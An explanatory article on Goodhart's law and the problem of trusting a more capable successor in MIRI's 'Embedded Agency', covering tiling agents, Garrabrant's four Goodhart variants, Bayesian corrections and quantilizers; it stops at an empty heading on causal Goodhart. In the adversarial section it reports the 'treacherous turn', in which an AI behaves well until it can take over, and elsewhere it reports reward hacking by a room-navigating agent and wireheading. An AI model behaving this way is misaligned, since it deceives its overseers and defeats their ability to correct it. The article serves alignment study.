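# Goodhart's Law and the Problem of Building a Trustworthy Successor in "Embedded Agency"

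## The problem of delegating to a more capable successor

In the theory of rational agents, robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can build a successor more capable than itself and be confident that the successor will reliably pursue its goals. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) named the problem in a series of illustrated posts in 2018, which became the paper *Embedded Agency* (2019). Part of their analysis rests on Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a statistical relationship tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. An initial agent can rarely state its goal exactly, so it gives its successor a substitute measure, and a capable successor may find ways to increase that measure without advancing the goal.

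### Agents inside the world they act on

Most formal models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can change it.

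The standard theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, a mathematical model by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, weights each by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of the environment's program in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could carry out this calculation, so AIXI is more powerful than any environment it considers, and none of those environments contains it. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they stand apart from the physical world, much as the mind does in Descartes' philosophy.

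Emmy, the other character in "Embedded Agency", acts in the real world. She is an embedded agent: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Because she is smaller than her environment, she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about the world. This rules out the usual form of Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a list of complete hypotheses and eliminates those that observations contradict. Her physical make-up raises the further worry that a process that can change her abilities can also change her values.

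Emmy may need to delegate because the world is big and her present abilities may be too weak for her goals. She can do so because she is made of parts, which lets her make tools, build another agent, or simply learn. Whichever she chooses, the result has to be more capable than she is now, or she gains nothing.

### Three forms of one problem

Economists speak of a principal-agent problem when one party relies on another to act on its behalf. In robust delegation the imbalance runs both ways. The initial agent decides exactly what the successor will be like, while the successor is far more intelligent than the agent that designed it. Demski and Garrabrant describe three forms:

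- In the AI alignment problem, a human tries to build an AI system that will help with the human's goals.
- In the tiling agents problem, an agent tries to make sure that it can trust its own future selves. A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would choose to keep it in its successors, as a tile repeats across a floor.
- In a harder version of the tiling problem, an AI system has to build a successor more intelligent than itself that remains trustworthy and helpful.

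Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to royal succession. A king may choose and educate his heir, but the heir will rule in circumstances the king did not foresee. Founders who want an organization to keep its purpose after they leave face much the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant trace the difficulty to two sources. First, an agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them out, which makes it hard to guarantee that a successor will serve them. Second, delegating saves work only if the successor acts with some independence, learning things the initial agent does not know and using skills it does not have, so the initial agent cannot specify the successor's conduct in advance. They worry less that the successor might be malicious than that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

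In a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), Garrabrant argued that building a successor and continuing to optimize stably over time are the same problem for an embedded agent. The agent's future self is part of the environment that its present actions help to shape, and so is any machine it builds. Garrabrant granted that the problem seems "a bit of a stretch" as a fundamental part of agency when framed as one of succession, but he thought it looks much more fundamental when framed as one of stable optimization over time. In his view, the two seem like separate problems only to someone who still pictures the agent as standing outside the world. Humans feel a large difference between them because they can change themselves over time far more easily than they can clone themselves and change the clone, but he regards that as a fact about humans. Demski later added a note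 to this effect to the post.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) had already built on a model by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which an agent's later versions are part of the environment. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximize expected reward, whereas an agent in Orseau and Ring's model has to convince itself that its future versions will behave well. The agent uses the same reasoning whether it plans to rewrite its whole architecture or leave its code alone.

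An agent's goals and plans may also fail to hold steady even if it merely carries on. A classic argument for Bayesian updating is that an agent that updates in any other way will work at least slightly against its own earlier actions. Embedded agents are too small to do Bayesian updating, so they tend to "get into wars with their future selves", as the full-text version of *Embedded Agency* puts it.

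Garrabrant's equivalence is persuasive as a claim about what an agent must establish before it can trust whatever comes after it, but it does not make the two tasks equally hard in practice. An agent that continues as itself starts with its own goals, whereas the builder of a new machine has to instill them. Demski and Garrabrant say that the builder faces this task "more directly".

### Why the successor's side is hard too

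Work on AI alignment usually asks how a person can judge the reliability of something more powerful than any person. Demski and Garrabrant ask the reader to consider the machine's side as well. They start from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised in 2016, in which a machine tries to help a human while working out what the human wants. They then ask the reader to imagine playing the machine's part, with a toddler as the human. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything in particular, or may be pursuing something that the adult can see is based on a confused picture of the world. The adult may also notice that the right choice of questions can make the toddler seem to want almost anything.

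The last possibility is the most troubling because it means that the helper can influence the evidence it is meant to learn from. Even a helper that sincerely wanted to help would still have to determine which of the toddler's apparent wants to serve. Supervision does not solve this problem either, because the helper has to be "bigger" in some sense to be worth having, which makes the toddler a poor supervisor.

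Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, illustrates how large this mismatch can be. An agent following the theory acts as it would have wanted to commit itself to acting before it learned anything. This removes conflicts between earlier and later selves, which is what a theory of delegation needs. But the earlier, less capable self then has to choose a response to every observation it might make. With two possible actions and twenty possible observations, an agent that waits for an observation compares two options, while one that plans everything beforehand compares 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million.

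### Trusting an agent whose actions one cannot predict

MIRI researchers had worked on the tiling form of the problem for several years before 2018. They called the central requirement Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, even though the agent can't predict exactly what that self will do. *New report* (2015), MIRI's announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that the agent can't do so because if it could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor.

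Everyday planning meets the requirement easily. A driver plans a route through an unfamiliar city and leaves the details to their future self. The engineers behind the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but as the article *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible continuations and could justifiably believe that it was trying to win. The standard theory does not allow for beliefs of this kind because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knows "my future self will act rationally" would therefore already know exactly which actions will follow.

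Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that accept a change to themselves only when they can prove that it does at least as well as a safe default. Their agents run into trouble on two sides:

- *The Löbian obstacle.* To approve a successor that uses the same proof system, the agent needs to know that whatever the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot establish that about itself, so the agent has to reject even obviously safe rewrites.
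- *The procrastination paradox.* Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when, and suppose it simply trusts its later self. It reasons that the later self will either press the button or have a good argument that someone will press it later still, so it can wait; every later self reasons identically, and the button stays unpressed forever.

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a proof system slightly weaker than its predecessor's. An agent that starts seven levels up can justify only seven rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of systems that removes this limit, but only for a restricted class of statements, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world".

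Probabilistic reasoning seemed to offer another way around the problem, since Löb's theorem does not carry over to it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take this approach in *Understanding Trust*, which sketches tiling theorems for agents that maximize expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another when it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. Under their assumptions, an agent that follows a version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it does not know which actions it will later take. These assumptions are demanding, because each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must know how good its best future action will be before it knows what the action is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move before finding the move. Probabilistic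 systems can also face the procrastination paradox, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it arose in an earlier one in almost the same form.

### Where proxies enter

All of this work takes the goal as given. The agents in Fallenstein and Soares's model have access to a formal definition of expected utility, and the open question is whether their successors will keep pursuing it. A proof that they will is only as useful as the definition, because even a perfectly trustworthy successor will leave out anything important that the definition leaves out.

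Value loading is the problem of giving an agent the goals its builder intends. Demski and Garrabrant see two main obstacles. People do not know exactly what they want, and optimization enlarges small differences between what they say they want and what they really want. If *G* is the goal and *M* is the proxy, the measure that the successor optimizes in the goal's place, then the error is *X* = *M* − *G*. If *X* were zero for every option, the successor would be optimizing the goal itself and the difficulty would disappear. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same point about present-day machine learning, where the objective that developers specify is usually a proxy because high-level human goals are hard to express mathematically. It adds that training never satisfies even the specified objective perfectly, so there is a second gap between the proxy and what the trained model does.

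The royal analogy can show how a small error grows. Suppose the king tells his heir to keep the treasury full, intending that the realm should prosper. An heir of ordinary ability knows a few ways to raise revenue, most of which depend on prosperous subjects, so *M* and *G* rise together. A far more capable heir can compare thousands of schemes, and the one that fills the treasury fastest may be to sell the grain stores abroad during a famine. Both heirs follow the same instruction, but the more capable one searches harder and is therefore more likely to find the rare options where *X* is large.

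Demski and Garrabrant call this enlargement of small errors Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England around 1970, when economists disagreed about whether the public's demand for money was predictable. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank had him test this on British data, and that he found a quite stable relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the result as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending, because if the relationship held, changing interest rates would be enough to keep money growth in check. The Bank dropped the controls in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, a measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship predicted, even though interest rates had reached 13% by the autumn of 1973. Goodhart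 attributed this mainly to the removal of the controls, which led banks to compete for deposits by offering much better interest. At times a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money.

Similar equations failed in most developed countries in those years, and they almost always failed worst for the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The paper is easiest to find in a reprint, Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark "a humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with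 the Lucas critique, a more rigorous argument from the same period that people change their behavior when the policy that governs them changes.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the spread of audit in British universities. Her sentence concerns the quality of a measure, and its setting suggests people who know they are being assessed and adjust their work to suit. Goodhart's own version concerns a relationship between two quantities and does not require anyone to game the measure. It therefore fits delegation better, where the relationship at stake is between *M* and *G* and the pressure comes from the successor's own search. But Goodhart's quip about British money demand cannot show that the relationship will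 fail in a machine, or how badly. Showing that requires an account of the mechanisms, which Garrabrant began to separate in a 2017 classification of four variants of the law.

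## Four ways a proxy can fail: the classification of 2017 and 2018

Garrabrant posted his classification on 30 December 2017 on LessWrong, an online forum where researchers discuss AI alignment. He argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. The forum's page on *Goodhart's law* still used the four names in July 2026. Manheim and Garrabrant developed the post into a more formal paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse.

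Their model has a "regulator", which does the optimizing, and a system with many possible states. Each state *s* has a true value *G*(*s*) that the regulator does not know well enough to act on, so it acts on a proxy value *M*(*s*). In the simplest case, it sets a threshold *c* and allows only states with *M*(*s*) ≥ *c*. This kind of selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart requires the regulator to intervene in the system, and adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with different goals.

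### Regressional Goodhart

Selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the model *M* = *G* + *X*, *M* is the proxy, *G* is the goal, and *X* is random noise. An option with a very high *M* probably has a high *G*, but it probably has a high *X* too, so its *G* will predictably be lower than its *M*.

Suppose that *G* and *X* are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the two terms have the same distribution, each contributes half of a given score *M* on average. The expected value of *G* is therefore *M*/2, so an option that scores 4 has an expected *G* of only 2. A less noisy proxy narrows this gap. If the noise *X* has variance σ², the expected *G* is *M*/(1 + σ²), so halving the standard deviation of the noise raises the expected *G* at a score of 4 from 2 to 3.2.

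Garrabrant also compares percentiles. In this example, about one option in 430 scores 4 or more on *M*. If a regulator could rank options by *G* directly, an equally rare option would have a *G* of about 2.8, so ranking by *M* loses part of what the search could have achieved.

MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced the joint paper, illustrates each variant with basketball. For example, height correlates with basketball ability and directly helps players, but the best player at the time was 6'3", and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

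Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all, but Garrabrant considers it by far the most benign variant, because an option that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 3. The regulator should choose the option with the highest score and expect less from it than its score indicates, as a Bayesian estimate would. But *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) advises against optimizing too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

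### Extremal Goodhart

When a proxy is extremely high, conditions may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed its relationship to the goal. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8'11" because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. Anyone who predicted from his height that he would be excellent at basketball would have been badly wrong.

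Garrabrant's mathematical example starts with two correlated quantities, *M* and *G*, in a normal distribution. He then removes every point outside a large circle around the origin, as if those combinations were impossible. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard deviations are 1 and the circle has radius 5, someone who draws ten points and keeps the one with the highest *M* can expect an *M* of about 1.5 and a *G* of about 1.2. With a thousand draws, these rise to about 3.2 and 2.6, so searching harder has improved both.

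The trend line meets the circle at an *M* of about 3.9. Beyond that point the circle keeps *G* below the trend line, since *G* can be no greater than √(25 − *M*²). That limit is 2.2 when *M* is 4.5, and 1.0 when *M* is 4.9. With enough draws, the point with the highest *M* will lie close to *M* = 5 and *G* = 0. A statistician looking at the whole population would notice nothing unusual, because too few points lie near this edge to affect the correlation much.

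The same example shows how extremal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart. Without the circle, *G* still falls short of *M*, but drawing more points always raises the expected *G*, whereas with the circle, drawing more points eventually lowers it. When a reader asked whether extremal Goodhart was just a special case of regressional Goodhart, Garrabrant said it was not, but that the two cannot be completely separated because regressional Goodhart is always present.

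Another reader questioned whether extremal failures belong under Goodhart's law. Garrabrant's example was the human taste for sugar, which evolved when sugar was scarce and correlated with nutrition and survival. People now eat far too much sugar. The reader objected that this was merely extrapolating beyond the data. Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between past data and present conditions counts. In his view, a mismatch counts when conditions differ because the proxy is large, and the proxy is large because someone is optimizing for it.

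Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, the same relationship holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned only an approximation that works in the range it has observed. Suppose the true relationship is *G* = *M* − *M*³/100 and every past observation of *M* lies between −1 and 1. The cubic term never exceeds 0.01 there, so a straight line fits almost perfectly. But *G* peaks when *M* is about 5.8 and falls back to zero when *M* is 10. Manheim and Garrabrant say this often happens in machine learning when a model is too simple for the data, whereas Garrabrant's post pointed to models that fit their data too closely.

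In a *change of regime*, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes beyond some point. Their formula is *G* = *M* + *x* up to a boundary *a*, and *G* = *M* + *y* above it. For instance, an instrument may understate wind speeds above its design limit, so the link between measured wind and wind damage changes there. More data from below the boundary would improve an insufficient model, but it would not reveal a change of regime. Wadlow's case looks like a change of regime, since his height did not have the usual causes.

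### Causal Goodhart

If a proxy *M* is correlated with the goal *G* but does not cause it, raising the proxy may leave the goal unchanged. The correlation may exist because *G* causes *M*, or because a third factor causes both. In MIRI's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and starts practicing basketball. Height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other examples. In a commenter's version, height is the proxy again. A college team of the early 1900s gives its players high-heeled shoes because taller people play better, and ends up with slower players and more foot injuries.

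Garrabrant tests for this variant by replacing intervention with selection. A coach who recruits tall players will get better players on average, but making players taller with heels does not improve their skill. Similarly, choosing an algorithm for its performance on test inputs avoids causal Goodhart, because the choice does not change how the algorithm performs. Garrabrant thought people usually avoid crude errors of this kind, and in 2017 he could not think of a good example from AI.

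Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions that can break the relationship:

- *On a shared cause.* Two tests may correlate partly because both reward general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in every student, scores on both tests may rise, but the remaining correlation between them will probably be weaker. The result need not be worse overall, although further efforts based on one test will do less for the other.
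- *On an intermediary.* The goal may affect the metric only through some intermediate step. A student's knowledge determines their exam answers, for instance, and the answers determine the score. If someone supplies the answers, the score no longer depends on the knowledge.
- *On the metric itself.* A teacher who simply changes the grades raises *M* and does nothing for learning.

A regulator can also break a relationship that it has understood correctly. Someone who uses a good model of wind speeds to place windmills may build so many that the wind in the area changes and the model no longer applies. A regulator can also be wrong about the causes without producing causal Goodhart. It may believe that *M* directly reflects *G* when a hidden factor *X* drives both. If it only selects states with a high *M*, its mistake can worsen regressional or extremal Goodhart, but Manheim and Garrabrant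 do not count this as causal Goodhart because the regulator has not intervened.

### Adversarial Goodhart

Optimizing a proxy gives other agents a reason to tie their own goals to it. Suppose another agent has a goal *W* that competes with *G* for the same resources. If that agent knows the regulator will choose states with a high *M*, it has an incentive to make those states high in *W*, which lowers *G*. For example, aspiring professional basketball players may lie about their height. This variant requires a second agent that responds to the choice of proxy, whereas extremal Goodhart can happen with no other agent present. The two can combine, because an adversary can tamper more easily with the few states where *M* is extreme than with all of them.

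Garrabrant also used this variant to explain the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. Humans want good behavior forever, but they can select only for good behavior in training, when the system could not take over. A system with other aims therefore has reason to behave well only while it cannot take over.

Garrabrant considered adversarial Goodhart the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law, but the history fits this claim only loosely. The British banks that competed for deposits after 1971 had their own goals, but they did not need to know or care which measure of money the Bank of England was watching. They fit the 2018 paper's broader wording, in which an agent with different goals causes the collapse, better than Garrabrant's model of an agent that knowingly exploits the proxy.

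Manheim and Garrabrant split the adversarial variant according to whether the regulator has tried to influence the other agent. In *adversarial misalignment*, the regulator has made no such attempt, and the agent acts for its own reasons, knowing how the regulator will later select. In their formal example, the regulator uses the metric *M*<sub>R</sub> = *G*<sub>R</sub> + *X*, and the agent, having seen this choice, adopts *M*<sub>A</sub> = *G*<sub>A</sub> × *X*. If *X* is independent of the agent's goal and averages zero, *M*<sub>A</sub> does not correlate with that goal over all states. A product can be large because both factors are strongly positive or both are strongly negative, so by favoring a high *M*<sub>A</sub> the agent gets a mixture of states that are very good and very bad for it. The regulator then selects for a high *M*<sub>R</sub>, and therefore also for a high *X*, as in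 regressional Goodhart. This removes most of the states where both factors are negative and leaves the agent with those it wanted.

In a *cobra effect*, the regulator offers an incentive that adds the regulator's metric to the agent's goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British authorities in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and eventually there were more snakes than before. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the breeders changed a cause of the metric that had been constant or unnoticed when the authorities designed the scheme. The paper also describes a non-causal form, in which the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting. For example, a surgeon whose pay depends on survival rates might turn away the sickest patients, which would improve the figures without improving anyone's treatment.

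### Disputes over the categories

In the LessWrong post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* (24 December 2019), Grue_Slinky argued that regressional Goodhart is not an instance of Goodhart's law, since everyone already knows that a person who cannot measure something perfectly will not optimize it perfectly. Both common versions of the law, Strathern's and Goodhart's own, describe a measure or a regularity that gets worse under pressure. If seven-foot basketball players are better on average than 6'3" players, height is an imperfect guide to ability, but selecting players by height does not make it a worse one.

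The worked example supports this objection. The expected *G* is *M*/2 at a score of 1 and still *M*/2 at a score of 4, so the rule connecting them still holds. The correlation between *M* and *G* does weaken, from 0.71 across all options to only about 0.30 among the top 1% by *M*, because those options have similar scores while the noise still varies. Grue_Slinky mentions this effect but doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind, and would prefer to reserve the term for failures beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable. The post does allow for a narrower regressional category, covering cases where two highly correlated quantities diverge at the extremes more than people expect.

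Grue_Slinky seems right about the definition. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, and their simplest model of regressional Goodhart contains one only if a weaker correlation among the selected options counts as a collapse. But dropping the category would still be a mistake for anyone who has to rely on the scores, because a regulator that reads a score of 4 as a *G* of 4 will overestimate *G*, especially for the options it most wants to choose.

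Grue_Slinky's second complaint was that the adversarial category is far broader than the others. Grue_Slinky suggests dividing it by how someone who delegates to an agent might set the wrong incentives. The incentives may favor the wrong outcome overall, or they may favor the right outcome overall but go wrong locally. Under a tax of 10% on incomes up to $50,000 and 15% on the whole of any higher income, for example, a person who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, while one who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350. In a machine learning case, a programmer was training an agent to navigate a room, and an episode ended without penalty if the agent left. Negative rewards were plentiful and positive ones hard to reach, so the agent learned to leave at once. Grue_Slinky also asks whether executives who inflate reported earnings to collect bonuses belong in the same group as wireheading, in which an agent takes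 control of the signal meant to measure value.

Manheim replied under the post that much of his work either conceded or addressed these points. He said that he and Garrabrant had been clear that the adversarial variant was less well understood than the others, and that his later paper on systems with several agents had cleared up less of the confusion than he hoped. He still held to that paper's conclusion that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. He agreed that many of these failures are principal-agent problems, but said that some are tragedies of the commons and others involve one agent directly corrupting another.

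Manheim took the same view in a comment on Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation*, writing that a setting with several agents adds nothing special "in terms of metrics or models". Other agents do add coordination problems, competition for resources and strategic behavior, which can make matters much worse in practice. He thought these problems were closer to other difficulties of embedded agency, such as an agent's need for small models of complex systems and for a model of itself.

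If Manheim is right, regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart describe how the link between *M* and *G* fails, whereas adversarial Goodhart describes who makes it fail. The 2018 paper supports this view. In it, Manheim and Garrabrant say that an adversary works by worsening regressional error, pushing the system to extremes or intervening causally, and they class the ordinary cobra effect as a form of metric manipulation. They also say that the variants often occur together. A separate name for the adversarial case is still useful because an adversary adapts. A regulator that corrects for ordinary noise can expect the correction to keep working, but an opponent who learns of it will look for another error to exploit.

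People who tried to apply the categories also found the boundaries between them unclear. In *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy* (2018), Ben Pace could not decide how to classify the effect of power on arguments. Deceiving someone because that person is powerful is plainly adversarial, but people may also defer to the powerful more often without hostile intent, and Pace did not know which variant that was.

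Garrabrant never claimed that his list was complete, and Grue_Slinky's local failures suggest that it is not. The agent that left the room failed because its search was too weak to find the better option of staying and reaching the positive reward. That option would have scored higher on both the proxy and the goal, so the agent had not found an extreme state where the two diverge.

Mateusz (2025), in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, does claim to offer a complete classification, based on work at the research group Convergence Analysis. It sorts failures by what the optimizer misunderstood about the causes at work:

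- *Structure.* The optimizer is wrong about what causes what. Researchers developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, for example, but the plaques may be only a symptom.
- *Function.* It knows the causes but is wrong about the shape of the relationship, as with the belief that a little alcohol is better for health than none.
- *Randomness.* It is wrong about how chance varies, as when planners assume that very severe accidents are rarer than they are.

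Mateusz counts a result as a Goodhart failure only if the optimizer, on learning of it, would see that it should have acted differently. By that standard, the worked example of regressional Goodhart is not a failure, since the option with the highest *M* was the best choice available. Mateusz and Grue_Slinky agree on this. But the windmill builder fails if a better forecast would have led them to build fewer windmills, even though the original wind model was accurate.

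It is plausible that the categories are complete, but this follows largely from how Mateusz sets up the problem. A causal diagram in that framework consists of a structure, functions and random components, so any error in the diagram must involve at least one of them. The categories also include errors that have little to do with optimizing a proxy, such as the belief before Kepler that planets move in circles. Adversaries have no category of their own, and a process that works against the optimizer appears only as one reason a diagram that was once correct may be out of date when the optimizer acts on it.

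## How the four variants apply to a successor, 2018 to 2020

The optimizer in the 2018 classification could be a coach, a school or a central bank. In "Embedded Agency" it is the successor, which searches for high values of the proxy *M* much harder than the initial agent could. Demski and Garrabrant discuss ways to avoid each variant, but most of these methods require the initial agent to know things that an agent much smaller than its world may not know.

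### Regressional Goodhart and Bayesian estimates

To Demski and Garrabrant, regressional Goodhart seems the easiest variant to beat. They advise the agent to "just use Bayes", combining each reading of *M* with what it knows about the distributions of *G* and of the error. In the earlier worked example, this correction lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice, but in other cases it changes the choice too.

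Suppose *G* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *M* is either *G* + 10 or *G* − 10, with even odds. If *M* reads 11.2, *G* is either 1.2 or 21.2. Since *G* practically never reaches 21.2, it is almost certainly 1.2. If *M* reads −8.5, *G* is either 1.5 or −18.5, and almost certainly 1.5. The option with the lower reading is therefore the better choice. An agent that picks the option with the highest reading out of ten can expect a *G* of about 1.1, while one that picks the option with the highest Bayes estimate of *G* can expect about 1.5.

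Demski and Garrabrant see two problems with this remedy. Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and an agent should trust them only if realizability holds, meaning that one of the hypotheses it considers is true. In the example, the agent has to know the size of the errors. If the downward error were 8 instead of 10, the option with a reading of −8.5 would have a *G* of −0.5, and the agent would have picked the worse option.

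Demski withdrew the claim in June 2019, writing in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that Bayesian reasoning "doesn't even beat regressional Goodhart fully". One of his reasons was that Bayesian estimates are not always calibrated, which means that a systematic correction could sometimes improve them. Suppose the options an agent values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would notice this and lower those estimates, so its top choices might become options it values at 0.989. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses do not allow for the bias can see the same overestimate many times without correcting it. Even calibration is limited, because a learner acquires it through experience and has little experience of extreme values.

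Demski's other main argument was against the researcher Stuart Armstrong's proposal to give an AI system a probability distribution over possible goals instead of a single best guess. Demski objected that a weighted average of slightly wrong goals is also a slightly wrong goal. Even if the true goal is among the candidates, the agent may sacrifice it. Suppose the true goal has a weight of 0.4, and each candidate goal gives plans a value between 0 and 1. A plan that fully satisfies only the true goal scores 0.4, while a plan that fully satisfies all the others but not the true goal scores 0.6. Only a weight above ½ rules this out.

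Demski expected most real cases to be less severe, because the plausible candidates must all fit the same evidence and will agree about familiar plans. But a powerful search will also cover unfamiliar plans, where the candidates disagree more, and some of those plans may score very highly on most candidates and terribly on the true goal.

Armstrong replied under the post with three points:

- He agreed that realizability is necessary, but he defines the desired goal as the output of a specified process for constructing it from observations, so the correct goal is in the set by definition.
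- The agent does not have to foresee every future problem. It needs only a definition of the goal that will recognize a problem as one when it arises.
- The threshold of ½ assumes that the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If its value falls steeply when something essential is missing, the agent will be much less willing to sacrifice it.

The third point makes a large difference in the example. If the plan that neglects the true goal scores −10 on that goal instead of 0, the agent rejects the plan as long as the true goal has a weight above 1/12. But this works only if the designer knows that the losses are steep, and Armstrong said that a designer has to include such information to have any chance of defeating Goodhart's law. Demski agreed that further assumptions were necessary, but he was less comfortable with the first point because he doubted that humans have an exact utility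 function for the process to recover.

The *AISC team report* (2023), from a project at the AI Safety Camp, partly supports both sides. An agent with correct beliefs about *G* and the error avoids predictable disappointment. In one of the report's examples, some options are much noisier than others, so a very high reading probably comes from a noisy option, and the agent does better to choose an option with a moderate reading. But a real agent has only an estimate of the correct beliefs. The expected value it computes is then a proxy for the one it should compute, and maximizing that proxy is subject to Goodhart's law again. A successor with a probability distribution over goals therefore still maximizes a proxy, though a better one.

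Demski wrote in 2019 that he would probably edit the original claim. The 2020 version of "Embedded Agency" still advises readers to "just use Bayes", followed by the same two caveats. It includes the objection about realizability but not the arguments about calibration and mixtures of goals.

### Extremal Goodhart and quantilizers

Bayesian reasoning would also deal with extremal Goodhart in principle, if the agent's prior gave enough weight to every way the proxy might fail. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can anticipate the faults in a proposal that a successor has optimized to look good to that prior. Human judgment would also be unreliable against proposals optimized to look good to it, so the problem would remain even if the successor judged values exactly as a human does.

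"Embedded Agency" turns instead to a way of optimizing less, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed in 2015. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by *M* and picks at random from the top fraction *f*. The trusted distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them. The initial agent needs to know only that the average error under this distribution is at most *c*, not the error of any particular action.

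Suppose that *M* can overestimate *G* but never underestimates it. The average error is then made up of a contribution from the top fraction and a contribution from the rest:

*c* ≥ *f* × (average error in the top fraction) + (1 − *f*) × (average error in the rest)

The second term cannot be negative, so the average error in the top fraction is at most *c*/*f*. With 1,000 equally likely actions and an average error of 0.01, the total error is 10. In the worst case, all of it falls on the actions that rank highest. The average error is then 0.1 among the top 10% (100 actions) and 1 among the top 1% (10 actions). A maximizer might pick a single action with an error of 10. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper gives the same result in terms of cost. The average cost of drawing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of following the trusted distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100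 times.

Ryan Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, shows that the bound can fail if hidden errors don't always do harm. Suppose the ten highest-ranked actions each have an error of 100, while *M* underestimates each of the other 990 by 1. The average error is still 0.01, but the top 1% now has an average error of 100 instead of 1. The bound still holds if *c* limits the average size of the errors, so that overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel. Otherwise, Carey finds that only imitating the trusted distribution gives any guarantee. He thinks errors in both directions are realistic for a fully autonomous system, because its actions can have complex effects far into the future.

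Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from, and how to estimate *c* or choose an acceptable level of risk. They also worry about the temptation to lower *f*. Doing so will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

A quantilizer also probably does not tile, because it has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. MIRI's announcement had suggested that a quantilizer might avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is very improbable under the trusted distribution. This protection is limited. If building a maximizer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the trusted distribution and ranks near the top by *M*, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% has a 1 in 100 chance of building one.

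Even a quantilizer that did build quantilizers could lose its guaranteed limit on the risk of catastrophe. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski (2020) considered quantilizers that select systems, which then supply the trusted distribution and the value function for the next round. If the first trusted distribution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, drawing from the top 1% raises the limit to 1 in 100. If the next distribution carries that risk, a second round raises the limit to 1, and the guarantee is lost. Demski thought that each round might become better at detecting catastrophes, which would keep the total risk small, but he could not show that detection would improve fast enough. A badly chosen value function could also corrupt every later round. He concluded that safety would depend largely on the first distribution, and he suspected that quantilization "might not be the right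 way to go".

### Causal Goodhart and counterfactuals

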